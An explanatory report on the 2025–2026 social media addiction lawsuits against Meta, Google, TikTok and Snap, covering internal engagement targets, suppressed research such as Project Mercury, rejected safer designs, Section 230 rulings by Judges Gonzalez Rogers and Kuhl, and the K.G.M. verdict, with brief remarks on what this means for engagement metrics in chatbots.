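# What social media addiction litigation reveals about engagement optimization in conversational AI

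## What are the social media addiction cases about?

The social media addiction cases are several thousand lawsuits in American courts against Meta (which owns Instagram and Facebook), Google (which owns YouTube), TikTok, and Snap (which makes Snapchat). The plaintiffs include young people and their parents, school districts, states and Native American tribes. They allege that the companies designed their apps so that children would use them compulsively, and that the companies knew this was contributing to depression, anxiety, eating disorders and self-harm.

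The complaints focus on specific features. Two teenagers whose cases reached jury selection in October 2026 blamed autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, a feed that never ends. They said they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other apps at around 9, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Other plaintiffs cite constant notifications and filters that beautify a user's face.

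The companies deny all of this. At the first trial in Los Angeles, they argued that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness and that the plaintiff's troubles had other causes. Her medical records described abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). This is a serious defence, because depression in a teenager rarely has one cause and a court has to decide each teenager's case individually.

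### What the companies count

Engagement is how much people use a product. Companies usually measure it with a few numbers. Daily active users is the number of different people who open the app on a given day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as seven days. Time spent is the average number of minutes per user per day. A product can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a weather app may have excellent retention but almost no time spent. Engagement optimization means choosing or training a product to raise these numbers.

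An internal Meta memo presented in the Los Angeles courtroom included figures on user retention. By those figures, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, Michigan Public reports. Instagram's minimum age is 13.

None of these figures measures whether the user is better off. They are proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for something that is not. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the jury the standard argument for trusting them: if people were having a bad experience, "why would they keep using the product?" That inference is reasonable for most products, but it fails in the situation the plaintiffs describe, because a person who wants to stop and can't will also keep using the product, and looks the same on a retention chart as a happy customer. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified at a later trial that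 the company focused on how often and for how long people used its apps even where this hurt their mental well-being (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

Product teams mostly decide on features by running A/B tests, experiments that give two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. Suppose a video app's team wants to know whether to add autoplay. It picks 200,000 users at random and switches autoplay on for half of them. After two weeks, the group without autoplay averages 40 minutes a day and the group with it averages 43. Seven-day retention is 60.0% without autoplay and 60.6% with it. With 100,000 people in each group, chance alone would typically move the retention figure by about 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is probably real. The team launches any feature that raises time spent without lowering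 retention, so it launches autoplay. If the app has 50 million daily users and they all respond as the test group did, they will spend an extra 2.5 million hours a day watching videos.

The method is legitimate, and medical researchers use it to test drugs. The problem is the effects that nobody measured. Suppose the team had also asked both groups about sleep, and 12% of the first group but 14% of the second said the app had kept them up later than they intended. The company would then have good experimental evidence that autoplay makes some users lose sleep, and somebody would have to decide whether three more minutes a day justified that. A plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find a record of that decision.

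### The legal claims

Negligence is harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company in the same position would have anticipated that kind of harm. A design defect claim treats the app as a product, like a ladder or a car, and alleges that its design made it unreasonably dangerous. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company did not tell users about risks it knew or should have known about.

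School districts add a claim of public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with the health or safety of a whole community. They argue that the apps created a mental health crisis in their schools. The states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies from misleading the public, and on a federal law that restricts collecting data from children under 13.

Section 230, a provision of a 1996 statute, affects all of these cases. It generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post, so a lawsuit over a harmful video tends to fail early. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore targeted the design of the apps that deliver the video, and compared the apps to a "digital casino". The two sides in Los Angeles kept disputing where design ends and content begins, and the defendants repeatedly objected that the questioning had strayed into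 content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

### How the cases fit together

Nobody can hold thousands of trials, so the courts have gathered the cases into two large groups and a scattering of separate suits.

The federal cases form a multidistrict litigation (MDL 3047), a procedure that brings similar cases from around the country before one judge. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees it in northern California. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that it held 3,137 cases on 3 August 2026 and divides them into four tracks: injury suits by minors and parents, suits by school districts, a joint action by 29 state attorneys general, and a small set of suits by tribes.

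California's state courts run their own coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5255, under Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. It had nearly 3,000 cases by September 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026). Some states, including New Mexico and Tennessee, sued Meta separately in their own state courts.

Both judges use bellwether trials, early trials of single cases that show how the others may fare. A bellwether verdict decides only its own case, but lawyers on both sides learn from the trial how jurors respond to their evidence and roughly what the remaining cases are worth, which can push the parties toward a general settlement. Gonzalez Rogers selected 11 bellwethers, five injury cases and six school district cases.

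### What has happened so far

In November 2025 Kuhl rejected the companies' last attempt to keep the first California cases from a jury, as Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025) reported. Snap and TikTok then settled with the first plaintiff on confidential terms, and the trial went ahead against Meta and Google in early 2026.

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and set damages of $375 million. The verdict is weaker evidence about addiction than its size suggests, because much of the case concerned child predators on Instagram and Facebook. In a second phase, on 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). New Mexico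 also won a separate $25 billion judgment against Meta in October, but that case concerned privacy on Facebook and grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair (Schuettler, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

The Los Angeles verdict came on 25 March, a day after New Mexico's. The plaintiff was Kaley, a 20-year-old from Chico, California, who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Meta's share, $4.2 million, is about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) describes the findings as negligence in the design and operation of the platforms and a failure to warn. Michigan Public instead called the verdict the first time a jury had found that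 social media apps should be treated as defective products. The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the apps had created them.

In early June, Kuhl refused Meta and Google's request to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube was also appealing by September. So the one jury verdict for an individual who says these apps addicted her could still be overturned.

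The federal school cases were supposed to go to trial next. Breathitt County, a school district in Kentucky, had a trial against all four companies set for 15 June. Daily Journal's *3 social media giants settle with first bellwether plaintiff* (2026) reported on 20 May that Snap, TikTok and YouTube had settled. Meta settled later that month, so no jury heard the case. The four companies agreed to pay $27 million in total, including $9 million from Meta.

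In Los Angeles, the second individual plaintiff, a 15-year-old boy from Florida, was due to go to trial on 27 July. He settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta on 22 July. Meta paid him nothing. His lawyers cited the success of the litigation as a whole and his worries about enduring a trial of several weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

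The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, with a jury of eight to advise Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final ruling. The trial ended on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay the states $17 billion over ten years and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Meta puts the total at $18 billion, which apparently includes a large award for Texas. The deal covered nearly every state and ended a separate trial in Tennessee. New Mexico, which had already won in court, stayed out. So did Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms too soft, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). As of September, the agreement still needed the judge's approval. It does not affect the individual injury cases.

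That left the two teenagers, S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Kuhl had joined their cases for a single trial, and jury selection began on 28 October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before jury selection and with K.D.B. on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant. By 2 November Snap was also finalizing a settlement with both plaintiffs, on undisclosed terms, and the second Los Angeles trial was called off. Kuhl has set the next trials for 16 March and 6 August 2027.

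Snap and TikTok have now settled with all four of these individual plaintiffs and with Breathitt, but who settled and when is limited evidence about the claims themselves. The companies may fear juries, or they may have decided that a confidential payment costs less than a public trial. In Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, commented in July on the first verdict and the Florida boy's withdrawal. He judged that the two outcomes revealed more about how the parties were managing the cases than about the strength of the claims. The later settlements fit that reading. The record also shows little about what juries think of addictive design, because only one individual case has reached a verdict, and that verdict is on appeal.

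The evidence that came out in these cases, such as a memo about 11-year-olds, is equally informative whether a case ended in a verdict, a settlement or a withdrawal. It is also the part of the litigation most obviously relevant to other products, including chatbots. Biedscheid's August order in New Mexico already included restrictions on AI chatbots as well as limits on social media use.

A chatbot has no feed, infinite scroll or "like" count, and its words come from the company's own model, whereas Instagram and YouTube mostly show what other people have posted. But a chatbot company can still count daily users, retention and time spent, and it can run the same A/B tests, including on the chatbot's personality or tone of voice. Which parts of the evidence against social media were about feeds, and which were about companies that set a target for use and learned what it was doing to users?

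## What did the companies' internal documents show?

Most of what the public knows about the companies' internal records comes from one brief, which lawyers for six school districts filed in the federal litigation on 21 November 2025. The brief, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), is more than 200 pages long and quotes hundreds of emails, chat messages, slides, surveys and depositions (sworn pretrial interviews conducted by lawyers).

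The districts' lawyers chose these quotations to persuade Judge Gonzalez Rogers that a jury had something to decide, after the companies asked her for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. A quotation in the brief is good evidence that somebody at the company wrote those words, but weaker evidence of what the company believed, because a reader can't see the rest of the page or any reply. The judge denied the companies' request in the Breathitt County case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, 2026), but the denial means only that the dispute should go to trial. In March 2026 the plaintiffs also filed partly unsealed copies of some Meta exhibits, according to the court's docket.

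Meta takes up about 65 pages, TikTok about 39, and Snap and YouTube about 35 each, although redactions hide most of TikTok's figures. The lawyers accuse all four companies of pursuing school-aged children, knowing about harm and failing to take reasonable care.

The evidence falls into five kinds:

1. a numerical target for how much people use the product;
2. internal research on compulsive use or harm;
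3. a safer design that the company tested, or whose effects it estimated;
4. a decision to reject, delay or weaken that design because use would fall;
5. a public statement at odds with what staff knew.

The plaintiffs say the companies wanted more use, learned that some of it was harmful, rejected available remedies to protect use, and told the public something else. Their case depends on the combination, because nearly every company sets growth targets, and studying harm is better than avoiding the subject.

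### Targets for use

Meta's documents contain figures for time spent across about a decade, and one set applied to American teenagers.

| Period | Figure | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2014, Meta | Time spent to grow by 5% | Document quoted by plaintiffs |
| 2016, Meta | Time spent to grow by 12% | Document; Zuckerberg confirmed the figure at his deposition |
| Second half of 2017, Instagram | 12.1 million US teenage accounts active each day; 28 minutes of time spent | Document quoted by plaintiffs |
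| 2023, Instagram | 40 minutes for each of 1.5 billion daily users | Document quoted by plaintiffs |
| 2026, Instagram | 46 minutes for each of 1.95 billion daily users | Same document |

Multiplying the last two rows gives 60 billion minutes a day in 2023 and about 90 billion in 2026. Most of that growth would come from 30% more users, and the rest from each user staying 15% longer.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said at his deposition that Zuckerberg was suggesting teenagers' time spent as "our top goal in 2017". Joshua Simons, a research scientist at Facebook from 2018 to 2022, testified at his deposition that teams that significantly boosted engagement received bonuses. The bonuses matter more than the target because they influence many small decisions that no executive reviews.

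Teenagers were valuable to Meta because they kept using its products. In a document the plaintiffs quote, Meta's staff estimated that someone who joined Facebook at 13 had a lifetime value of about $350, more than someone who joined later in their teens, and attributed this to "very high long-term retention". The memo about 11-year-olds returning to Instagram fits this pattern, and it is one of the few internal documents known to have been shown to a jury.

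TikTok called time in the app "stay duration", and a document quoted by the plaintiffs described it as a "top-level metric". The company set a figure for average daily use in 2022, but it is redacted in the public copy of the brief. Staff also identified a "habit moment", which came after about 260 videos in a user's first week. The plaintiffs' lawyers interpret this as the point where use stops being voluntary, but growth teams often use the phrase to mean the amount of early use after which newcomers tend to stay.

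Targets from 2014 or 2017 are also poor evidence of how a company runs today, since companies often drop targets. The 2023 and 2026 figures are recent enough, but they may be forecasts rather than targets. "Targets" is the lawyers' word, and the language they quote from the document would fit either equally well.

### Research on compulsive use

Meta's researchers were careful about the word "addiction". When one asked in writing whether to use it, the answer was "we would never want to say that!" They settled on "problematic use" and defined it fairly strictly. A person had to report experiencing two things "very often" or "all the time": a lack of control or guilt over using Facebook, and damage to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity.

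The survey results are public in passages that the plaintiffs selected. In 2018, Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and matched their answers to a month of their activity. The researchers classed 3.1% as severe cases and 55% as mild ones. In 2019, they surveyed 42,000 people in several countries with revised questions and got 12.5%.

The researchers had changed both the questions and the population, which moved the estimate, so this fourfold jump doesn't mean the problem quadrupled in a year, and no single one of these percentages is very reliable. Even the lowest represents a great many people, as Zuckerberg acknowledged at his deposition when he calculated that 3% of billions is "millions of people".

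The later studies concentrated on teenagers. In 2023 Meta began following 4,000 of them in the United States through a school year. In early results, 37% fell into a "low attentiveness" group on Instagram, meaning they used it out of habit or without quite intending to, and 28% reported trouble controlling their use. Neither family income nor parental supervision was associated with attentiveness. In a separate survey that year of 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries, people who reported low control also reported around 20% more interference with school, work or relationships.

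The plaintiffs are not careful enough with some of the other numbers. In a survey of 2,503 teenagers, 41% said that feeling unattractive started on Instagram, but that percentage covers only those who had felt unattractive. One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, and the lawyers cite that figure without saying how many said it made them feel better.

In 2021, after the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked some of Meta's research, the company published annotated versions of the slides that criticized the methods and played down the findings. Staff who had done the work were furious, and one wrote that the company was "throwing us under the bus". Another accepted that Meta had to defend itself against the claim of causation, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility for bad experiences that it could do more to limit. That view seems about right, because a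 survey that is too weak to prove that Instagram causes depression can still be a good reason to change the app.

The harshest language comes from a chat in which a researcher called Instagram "a drug" and its staff "basically pushers", but the chat is almost worthless as evidence about teenagers. A more useful comment came in December 2020 from a senior data scientist who had a doctorate in neuroscience and had taught a university course on addiction. The scientist worried that "driving sessions", or getting people to open the app more often, rewarded the company for making its product more addictive without making it much more valuable, and compared the app's unpredictable rewards to a slot machine's. The comment is useful because an employee with relevant training connected the target to the harm in writing before most of the lawsuits existed.

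TikTok's safety staff reached a similar view in 2021. In an analysis the plaintiffs quote, they wrote that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that it correlated with anxiety and with loss of memory formation and empathy. They also wrote that the main thing that put people off using TikTok was the belief that it was addictive, which gave the company a commercial reason to care. A slide from Google, a rival, which the plaintiffs also quote, described TikTok as potentially "extremely addictive".

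### Project Mercury

Surveys like these can't separate cause from effect, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to scroll more. In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to deal with that problem.

Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while a comparison group carried on as normal. It would work with the survey firm Nielsen and combine questionnaires, its own logs, and data on how people used their phones. The researchers wanted to measure well-being, political polarization, news consumption and daily social contact. They thought their design was "of much higher quality" than those in the outside literature.

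The known result comes from pilot tests and covers less than the project planned to study. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others), according to slides from September 2020. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta then halted the project and said internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the findings.

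Meta's objection has some merit. Random assignment addresses the concern that unhappy people choose to use Facebook more, but participants still know whether they have quit. Someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for them may well report feeling better after a week away. Drug trials use placebos to control for such expectations. But the design had this weakness from the beginning, when the researchers were praising it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage. A colleague wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", a narrower claim than one about depression.

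The plaintiffs quote no sample size, effect size or margin of error for the Mercury pilot. Its result concerns Facebook, not Instagram, and nothing in their account suggests that the participants were teenagers. Mercury is therefore modest evidence about what social media does to people. It is much better evidence about how Meta handled an unwelcome result, because Meta could have run a better study if it distrusted the pilot, but it stopped the research instead. One employee asked whether keeping bad results quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies. The plaintiffs chose all the quotations from the emails and slides.

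### Safer designs and what they would have cost

The plaintiffs' strongest evidence comes from a few episodes in which staff proposed a specific change and someone worked out how it would affect usage.

The best-documented experiment is Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on Instagram posts. Mosseri announced an American test in 2019. Meta's researchers found that people who couldn't see the counts were "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves", and that both teenagers and adults compared likes less often. The change also cut advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%, which is about seven seconds for someone who uses Instagram for 40 minutes a day.

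Meta shelved the feature after reviewing the tests in early 2020, then brought it back in 2021 as an optional setting. Zuckerberg had written that there was "something nice" about not counting likes but that he was unconvinced a full rollout would be positive. The plaintiffs report that the benefit was statistically significant but don't report its size, and if it was small, he may have had a point. They also quote employees who thought the evidence was as good as such evidence ever gets and doubted that any well-being feature could pass if this one failed.

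The clearest record of a decision concerns whether to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. Instagram's researchers recommended this in 2019, mainly to stop strangers contacting teenagers. Staff estimated that it would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. In August 2020 the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, and it predicted a loss of 2.2% of daily teenage users within five years.

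Meta did not launch the private default that year. Somebody at the company later wrote that "the growth impact was too high". In March 2021 Meta introduced a weaker version for new users under 16, who saw the private option already selected when they signed up. It did not make accounts private by default for all teenagers until the end of 2024. One employee, however, complained that the change had badly hurt teenage engagement with "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", Meta's measures of abuse on its platforms. This episode is more about contact with strangers than compulsive use, but it shows more plainly than any other what each team wanted.

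Meta never properly tested Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes. Staff knew in 2021 that few people look through their settings and that the reminder would work best if it was on by default. But the team couldn't test that version on new teenage users because leadership considered it a "one-way door", meaning that removing it after launch would look terrible. Meta predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use the reminder if it was optional. It then released the reminder as an option, and adoption was 0.45%.

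Other optional protections had similarly low uptake. Quiet Mode, which limits notifications, reached 0.26% of Instagram users, six years after staff first proposed something like it. Among young Instagram users, 3.48% turned on the controls for hiding likes between January 2023 and March 2025. These figures weaken the companies' best general defence, that they have launched many protections, because optional protections do little for users who never turn them on.

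When TikTok tested a screen-time tool for minors, its guardrail metric was stay duration, or time spent on the app. Product teams usually give an A/B test a few guardrail metrics, which are numbers that must not get worse while the team tries to improve something else. The report on the test noted with approval that stay duration had not changed significantly. Another planning document stated, "Our goal is not to reduce time spent." The company also limited how much any screen-time project could reduce that time, but the limit itself is redacted.

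In late 2022 TikTok's safety staff proposed a hard limit on teenagers' daily use, but the government relations team wanted one that teenagers could turn off. The company chose a 60-minute default limit that users could bypass by typing a four-digit code. By then ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had set much stricter limits on Douyin, its Chinese version of the app, where verified users under 14 got 40 minutes a day and no access between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Because Douyin operates under Chinese law, the comparison is better evidence of what ByteDance could build than of what it would choose freely. The evidence about TikTok comes partly from quoted documents and partly from deposition testimony.

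A few witnesses testified to the general pattern. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023, said at her deposition that it was "generally pretty difficult to make safety changes that might impact growth". Her account fits the documents, though former employees who testify against a company may hold grudges against it.

The companies' most interesting reply is that users may move to a competitor if an app restricts them. In May 2020 Zuckerberg lifted a temporary ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, although most of the 18 outside experts Meta had consulted supported prohibiting them. He stopped Instagram from promoting the filters in its gallery. One of the "key considerations" in the internal papers was that users might go elsewhere. Meta made the same argument after settling with the states in August 2026, saying that teenagers who meet restrictions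 on one app "simply move to another", as KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026) reported.

If that is true, a company that acts alone loses users and protects few of them. But the argument is stronger for some features than for others. A girl who wants a face-altering filter can find one in another app. It is harder to believe that many teenagers would leave Instagram because it reminded them to take a break, and Meta never tested whether they would.

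### What the companies told the public

Zuckerberg agreed at his deposition that he had told Congress three times, under oath, that he didn't give his teams goals of increasing the time people spend. The plaintiffs call this a lie and point to targets for time spent. He made the denial in the present tense, so an old target doesn't contradict it. A Facebook document from 2019, which describes time spent as "ahead of H1 goal", and Instagram's figures for 2023 are more awkward for him.

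In December 2020, three months after the Mercury slides, Meta answered written questions from the Senate, including whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. Meta answered "No", and gave the same answer about anxiety. Mercury doesn't strictly contradict this, because nothing indicates that it studied teenage girls. An honest reply would still have mentioned that a recent experiment had found lower depression and anxiety among people who stopped using Facebook. Meta's answer is an official record, but the plaintiffs selected the internal research it is compared with here.

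Some of the public statements were true but left out important figures. Meta published an estimate that at most 3.1% of American Facebook users experienced problematic use. It omitted the 55% its researchers had classed as mild cases, and according to the plaintiffs it never published the later figure of 12.5%. When Meta launched Take a Break, it announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. With adoption at 0.45%, about four in every thousand users would have kept it on.

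TikTok rushed out new parental controls in early 2023 to have them ready when its chief executive, Shou Chew, testified to Congress on 23 March. Staff internally described its parental-control feature as a "PR defensive weapon". The company had found in tests that its screen-time tools made no measurable difference to how long minors spent on the app, and a witness testified in a deposition that it was "not practice to disclose" such results.

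Legally, calling any of this deception requires a specific statement and proof that it was misleading. In the states' case against Meta, neither side had yet identified the statements behind the deception claims at a hearing on 15 April 2026, according to a footnote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge declined to rule on them and told the states to name them before trial.

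### The edited report

That trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. According to Law360's *'Profits Won'*, the states' lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. On the first day, a former Facebook employee testified that the company had played down internal research and other warnings. The jury also heard from current and former staff who had worked on research into users' experiences.

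The sharpest dispute was over internal documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teen safety. Mosseri denied that this was a cover-up, testifying, "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," KTVU reported. His sworn testimony in open court is better evidence than a claim in a legal brief, but he was also an executive defending his own company.

Lawyers may edit corporate research for ordinary reasons, such as removing an unsupported claim or a participant's name, but they may also remove a finding because it would look bad in a lawsuit. Only a comparison of the two versions, along with the lawyers' reasons, could show which happened here. The plaintiffs' quotations show that researchers at Meta expected legal trouble. The 2023 study of 4,000 teenagers began only after senior leaders had resolved a "legal escalation", and somebody involved objected to giving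 it a catchy acronym because that would make it sound more interesting if it leaked. Meta settled with the states before the judge could make any finding about the report.

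## How did courts separate design from content?

Little of this evidence would have come out if the plaintiffs had sued over posts. A judge would probably have dismissed the case under Section 230 before their lawyers could demand emails from Meta.

Plaintiffs sued over the features that the companies themselves built to deliver posts. Judges disagreed about whether a lawsuit over an endless feed is about the feed or the posts in it.

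### Two earlier cases

The lawyers' best precedent was *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2021. Snapchat had a filter that showed a user's speed on a photo. According to Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), many users suspected that the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Two boys died in a crash minutes after one of them used the filter. The Ninth Circuit let their parents sue because Snap could have made its product safer without altering anything its users posted.

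Two years earlier, in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, the same court had ruled for the company. A man bought heroin from someone he met on a social networking site, and the fentanyl in it killed him. The site had used an algorithm to recommend a group to him and had notified him when other people posted there. The judges saw the recommendations and notifications as ways of passing on other people's messages, which Section 230 protects.

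An endless feed resembles both design and content. Meta built the feed, as Snap built its speed filter. But the filter worked without other people's posts, whereas a feed consists almost entirely of them.

### How two judges sorted the features

Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, complained that both sides had taken an "all or nothing" approach. The companies argued that Section 230 blocked every design claim, and the plaintiffs argued that it blocked none. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), she asked for each feature whether the company could fix the alleged defect without changing how it published other people's posts.

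The judge decided that companies could fix face-altering filters and age checks without publishing less. A child can suffer from seeing her own altered face whether or not she posts the picture, and a company that knew a user was 11 could tell a parent without removing any posts. But the judge thought that any fix for endless feeds and autoplay would mean publishing less.

The plaintiffs fought hardest over the recommendation algorithms. They argued that the algorithms did not really select information for anyone, and called them "automated attention farming" that picked whatever kept children watching. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument because, she wrote, it would remove protection from any website that made money by holding its users' interest.

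Section 230 covered notifications about other people's posts, but not Snapchat's own awards and trophies, because Snap created them. For the same reason, it may not cover replies written by AI companies' chatbots. The First Amendment did cover the awards, since deciding when and how often to send one's own messages is part of speaking.

Her treatment of time limits is the least satisfying part of the order. Plaintiffs could sue because an app lacked an optional time limit, but not because it lacked a default one. A default limit would reduce what the company published, whereas an optional one would leave that to the user. The reasoning is consistent, but it blocks claims about the kind of limit that would reach most children. Hardly anyone uses the optional kind, and adoption of Meta's break reminder was 0.45%.

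She also let the failure-to-warn claims proceed for every feature on the list, including those whose design she had found protected, because a company can warn users about a feature without changing any posts. The companies had not briefed the point. She took the same view in a 2024 order on claims that included the states' case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) held that Section 230 was "a fairly significant limitation" on those claims, but it allowed claims that Meta had failed to warn of known addiction risks to proceed. The duty to warn depends on what a company knew, so in federal court the internal research matters even when plaintiffs cannot challenge the feature's design.

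On 13 October 2023, a month before the first federal order, Judge Kuhl ruled on the California cases and reached a different answer on endless scrolling. She asked what had hurt the child. The plaintiffs alleged that the features kept them on the apps until they were addicted and losing sleep, whatever they were watching. Kuhl concluded that this claim was about the company's own conduct, so Section 230 did not apply.

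| Design feature | Gonzalez Rogers (federal) | Kuhl (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Endless feeds and autoplay | Section 230 blocks the claim | Claim can proceed |
| Algorithms that choose posts to keep people watching | Section 230 blocks the claim | The surviving claim does not challenge the choice of posts |
| Notifications about other people's posts | Section 230 blocks the claim | Claim over notifications at night can proceed |
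| The company's own awards and rewards | First Amendment blocks the claim over their timing | Claim over rewards such as streaks can proceed |
| Face-altering filters | Claim can proceed | Claim can proceed |
| Weak parental supervision | Claim over parental controls can proceed | Claim over features that hide a child's use can proceed |

Some of the difference comes from procedure. California judges can't strike part of a claim at this stage, so once Kuhl found a few allegations that Section 230 did not cover, the whole negligence claim went forward. She did not have to rule on every feature, and she returned to some of them in a 2024 order.

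But the judges also applied different tests. In federal court, Gonzalez Rogers looked at what the company would have to change, while in California court, Kuhl looked at what caused the injury. A claim over endless scrolling fails the federal test because ending the feed means showing fewer posts, but it passes the California test because a teenager can lose a night's sleep scrolling through almost any posts.

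On the First Amendment, Kuhl borrowed a comparison from an older case about books, which distinguished the paper and print in a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets from the ideas in it. She thought the apps' design features were more like the paper. The comparison works well for a "like" count but less well for a feed, because a feed, unlike paper, determines what the user sees next.

Kuhl was stricter than her federal colleague in holding that the platforms were not "products" at all under product liability law, and she dismissed the claims that required them to be. That left mainly ordinary negligence claims, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed what it knew. The later Los Angeles verdict was therefore a finding of negligence, although Michigan Public described it as a finding that the apps were defective products.

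### K.G.M. before the jury

K.G.M. is Kaley, the plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial. In testimony quoted in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), she said that Instagram's infinite scroll had harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction. She also said that using social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression and made her feel more insecure.

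The plaintiffs needed scientists to support their case about design. The companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts, but in September 2025 she allowed ten to testify. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that many of the studies they relied on had found correlations between social media and mental health regardless of what the minors were viewing. Such studies suit a case about design because they don't depend on particular posts, but like Meta's own surveys, they are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

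In the same ruling, Kuhl stated the rule for the trial. A company could be liable if its negligence in designing or operating its platform was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's injury, but not for deciding to allow certain content.

Meta and Google then asked Kuhl to decide the case without a jury. Meta wanted separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings, but she refused because California law did not allow her to decide a claim piece by piece. Probably the best fact Meta raised was that K.G.M. had said she used Instagram rather than Facebook because she liked the content there. Kuhl answered that K.G.M.'s reason for starting might well be relevant, but that there was also evidence about what had kept her using the app. The companies could still tell the jury that content had caused K.G.M.'s injuries.

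Nobody disputed that K.G.M. and her mother had never seen a warning about Instagram's safety. Her mother learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after K.G.M. had started using the apps, and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier. Meta replied that a warning would have made no difference, because K.G.M. hadn't read Instagram's terms of service. But few children read terms of service, and the plaintiffs' expert had in mind large, prominent warnings.

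At trial the jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M.'s harm. They also considered whether each company had failed to warn of the risks. Kuhl repeatedly told them not to consider content.

"Substantial factor" is California's usual test when an injury has several causes. A cause counts if it contributed in more than a trivial way, even if something else contributed more. The evidence of abuse at home therefore didn't defeat K.G.M.'s claim, because the jurors could believe all of it and still find that the apps had made her worse.

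The jury found for the plaintiff on both negligence and warnings. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta's share of the $3 million in compensation was $2.1 million and YouTube's was $900,000. *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reported that the jury also found the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That finding allowed punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. The jury awarded another $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube in punitive damages, according to *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026).

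The lawyers talked about infinite scroll and autoplay, but the jury's finding on causation was about the design or operation of each platform. That finding doesn't establish how much either feature contributed, or whether K.G.M. would have been well without them.

### The order of 9 June 2026

After the trial, Meta argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platform. It said that the messages, likes and photos drew her in, and that the features merely published them.

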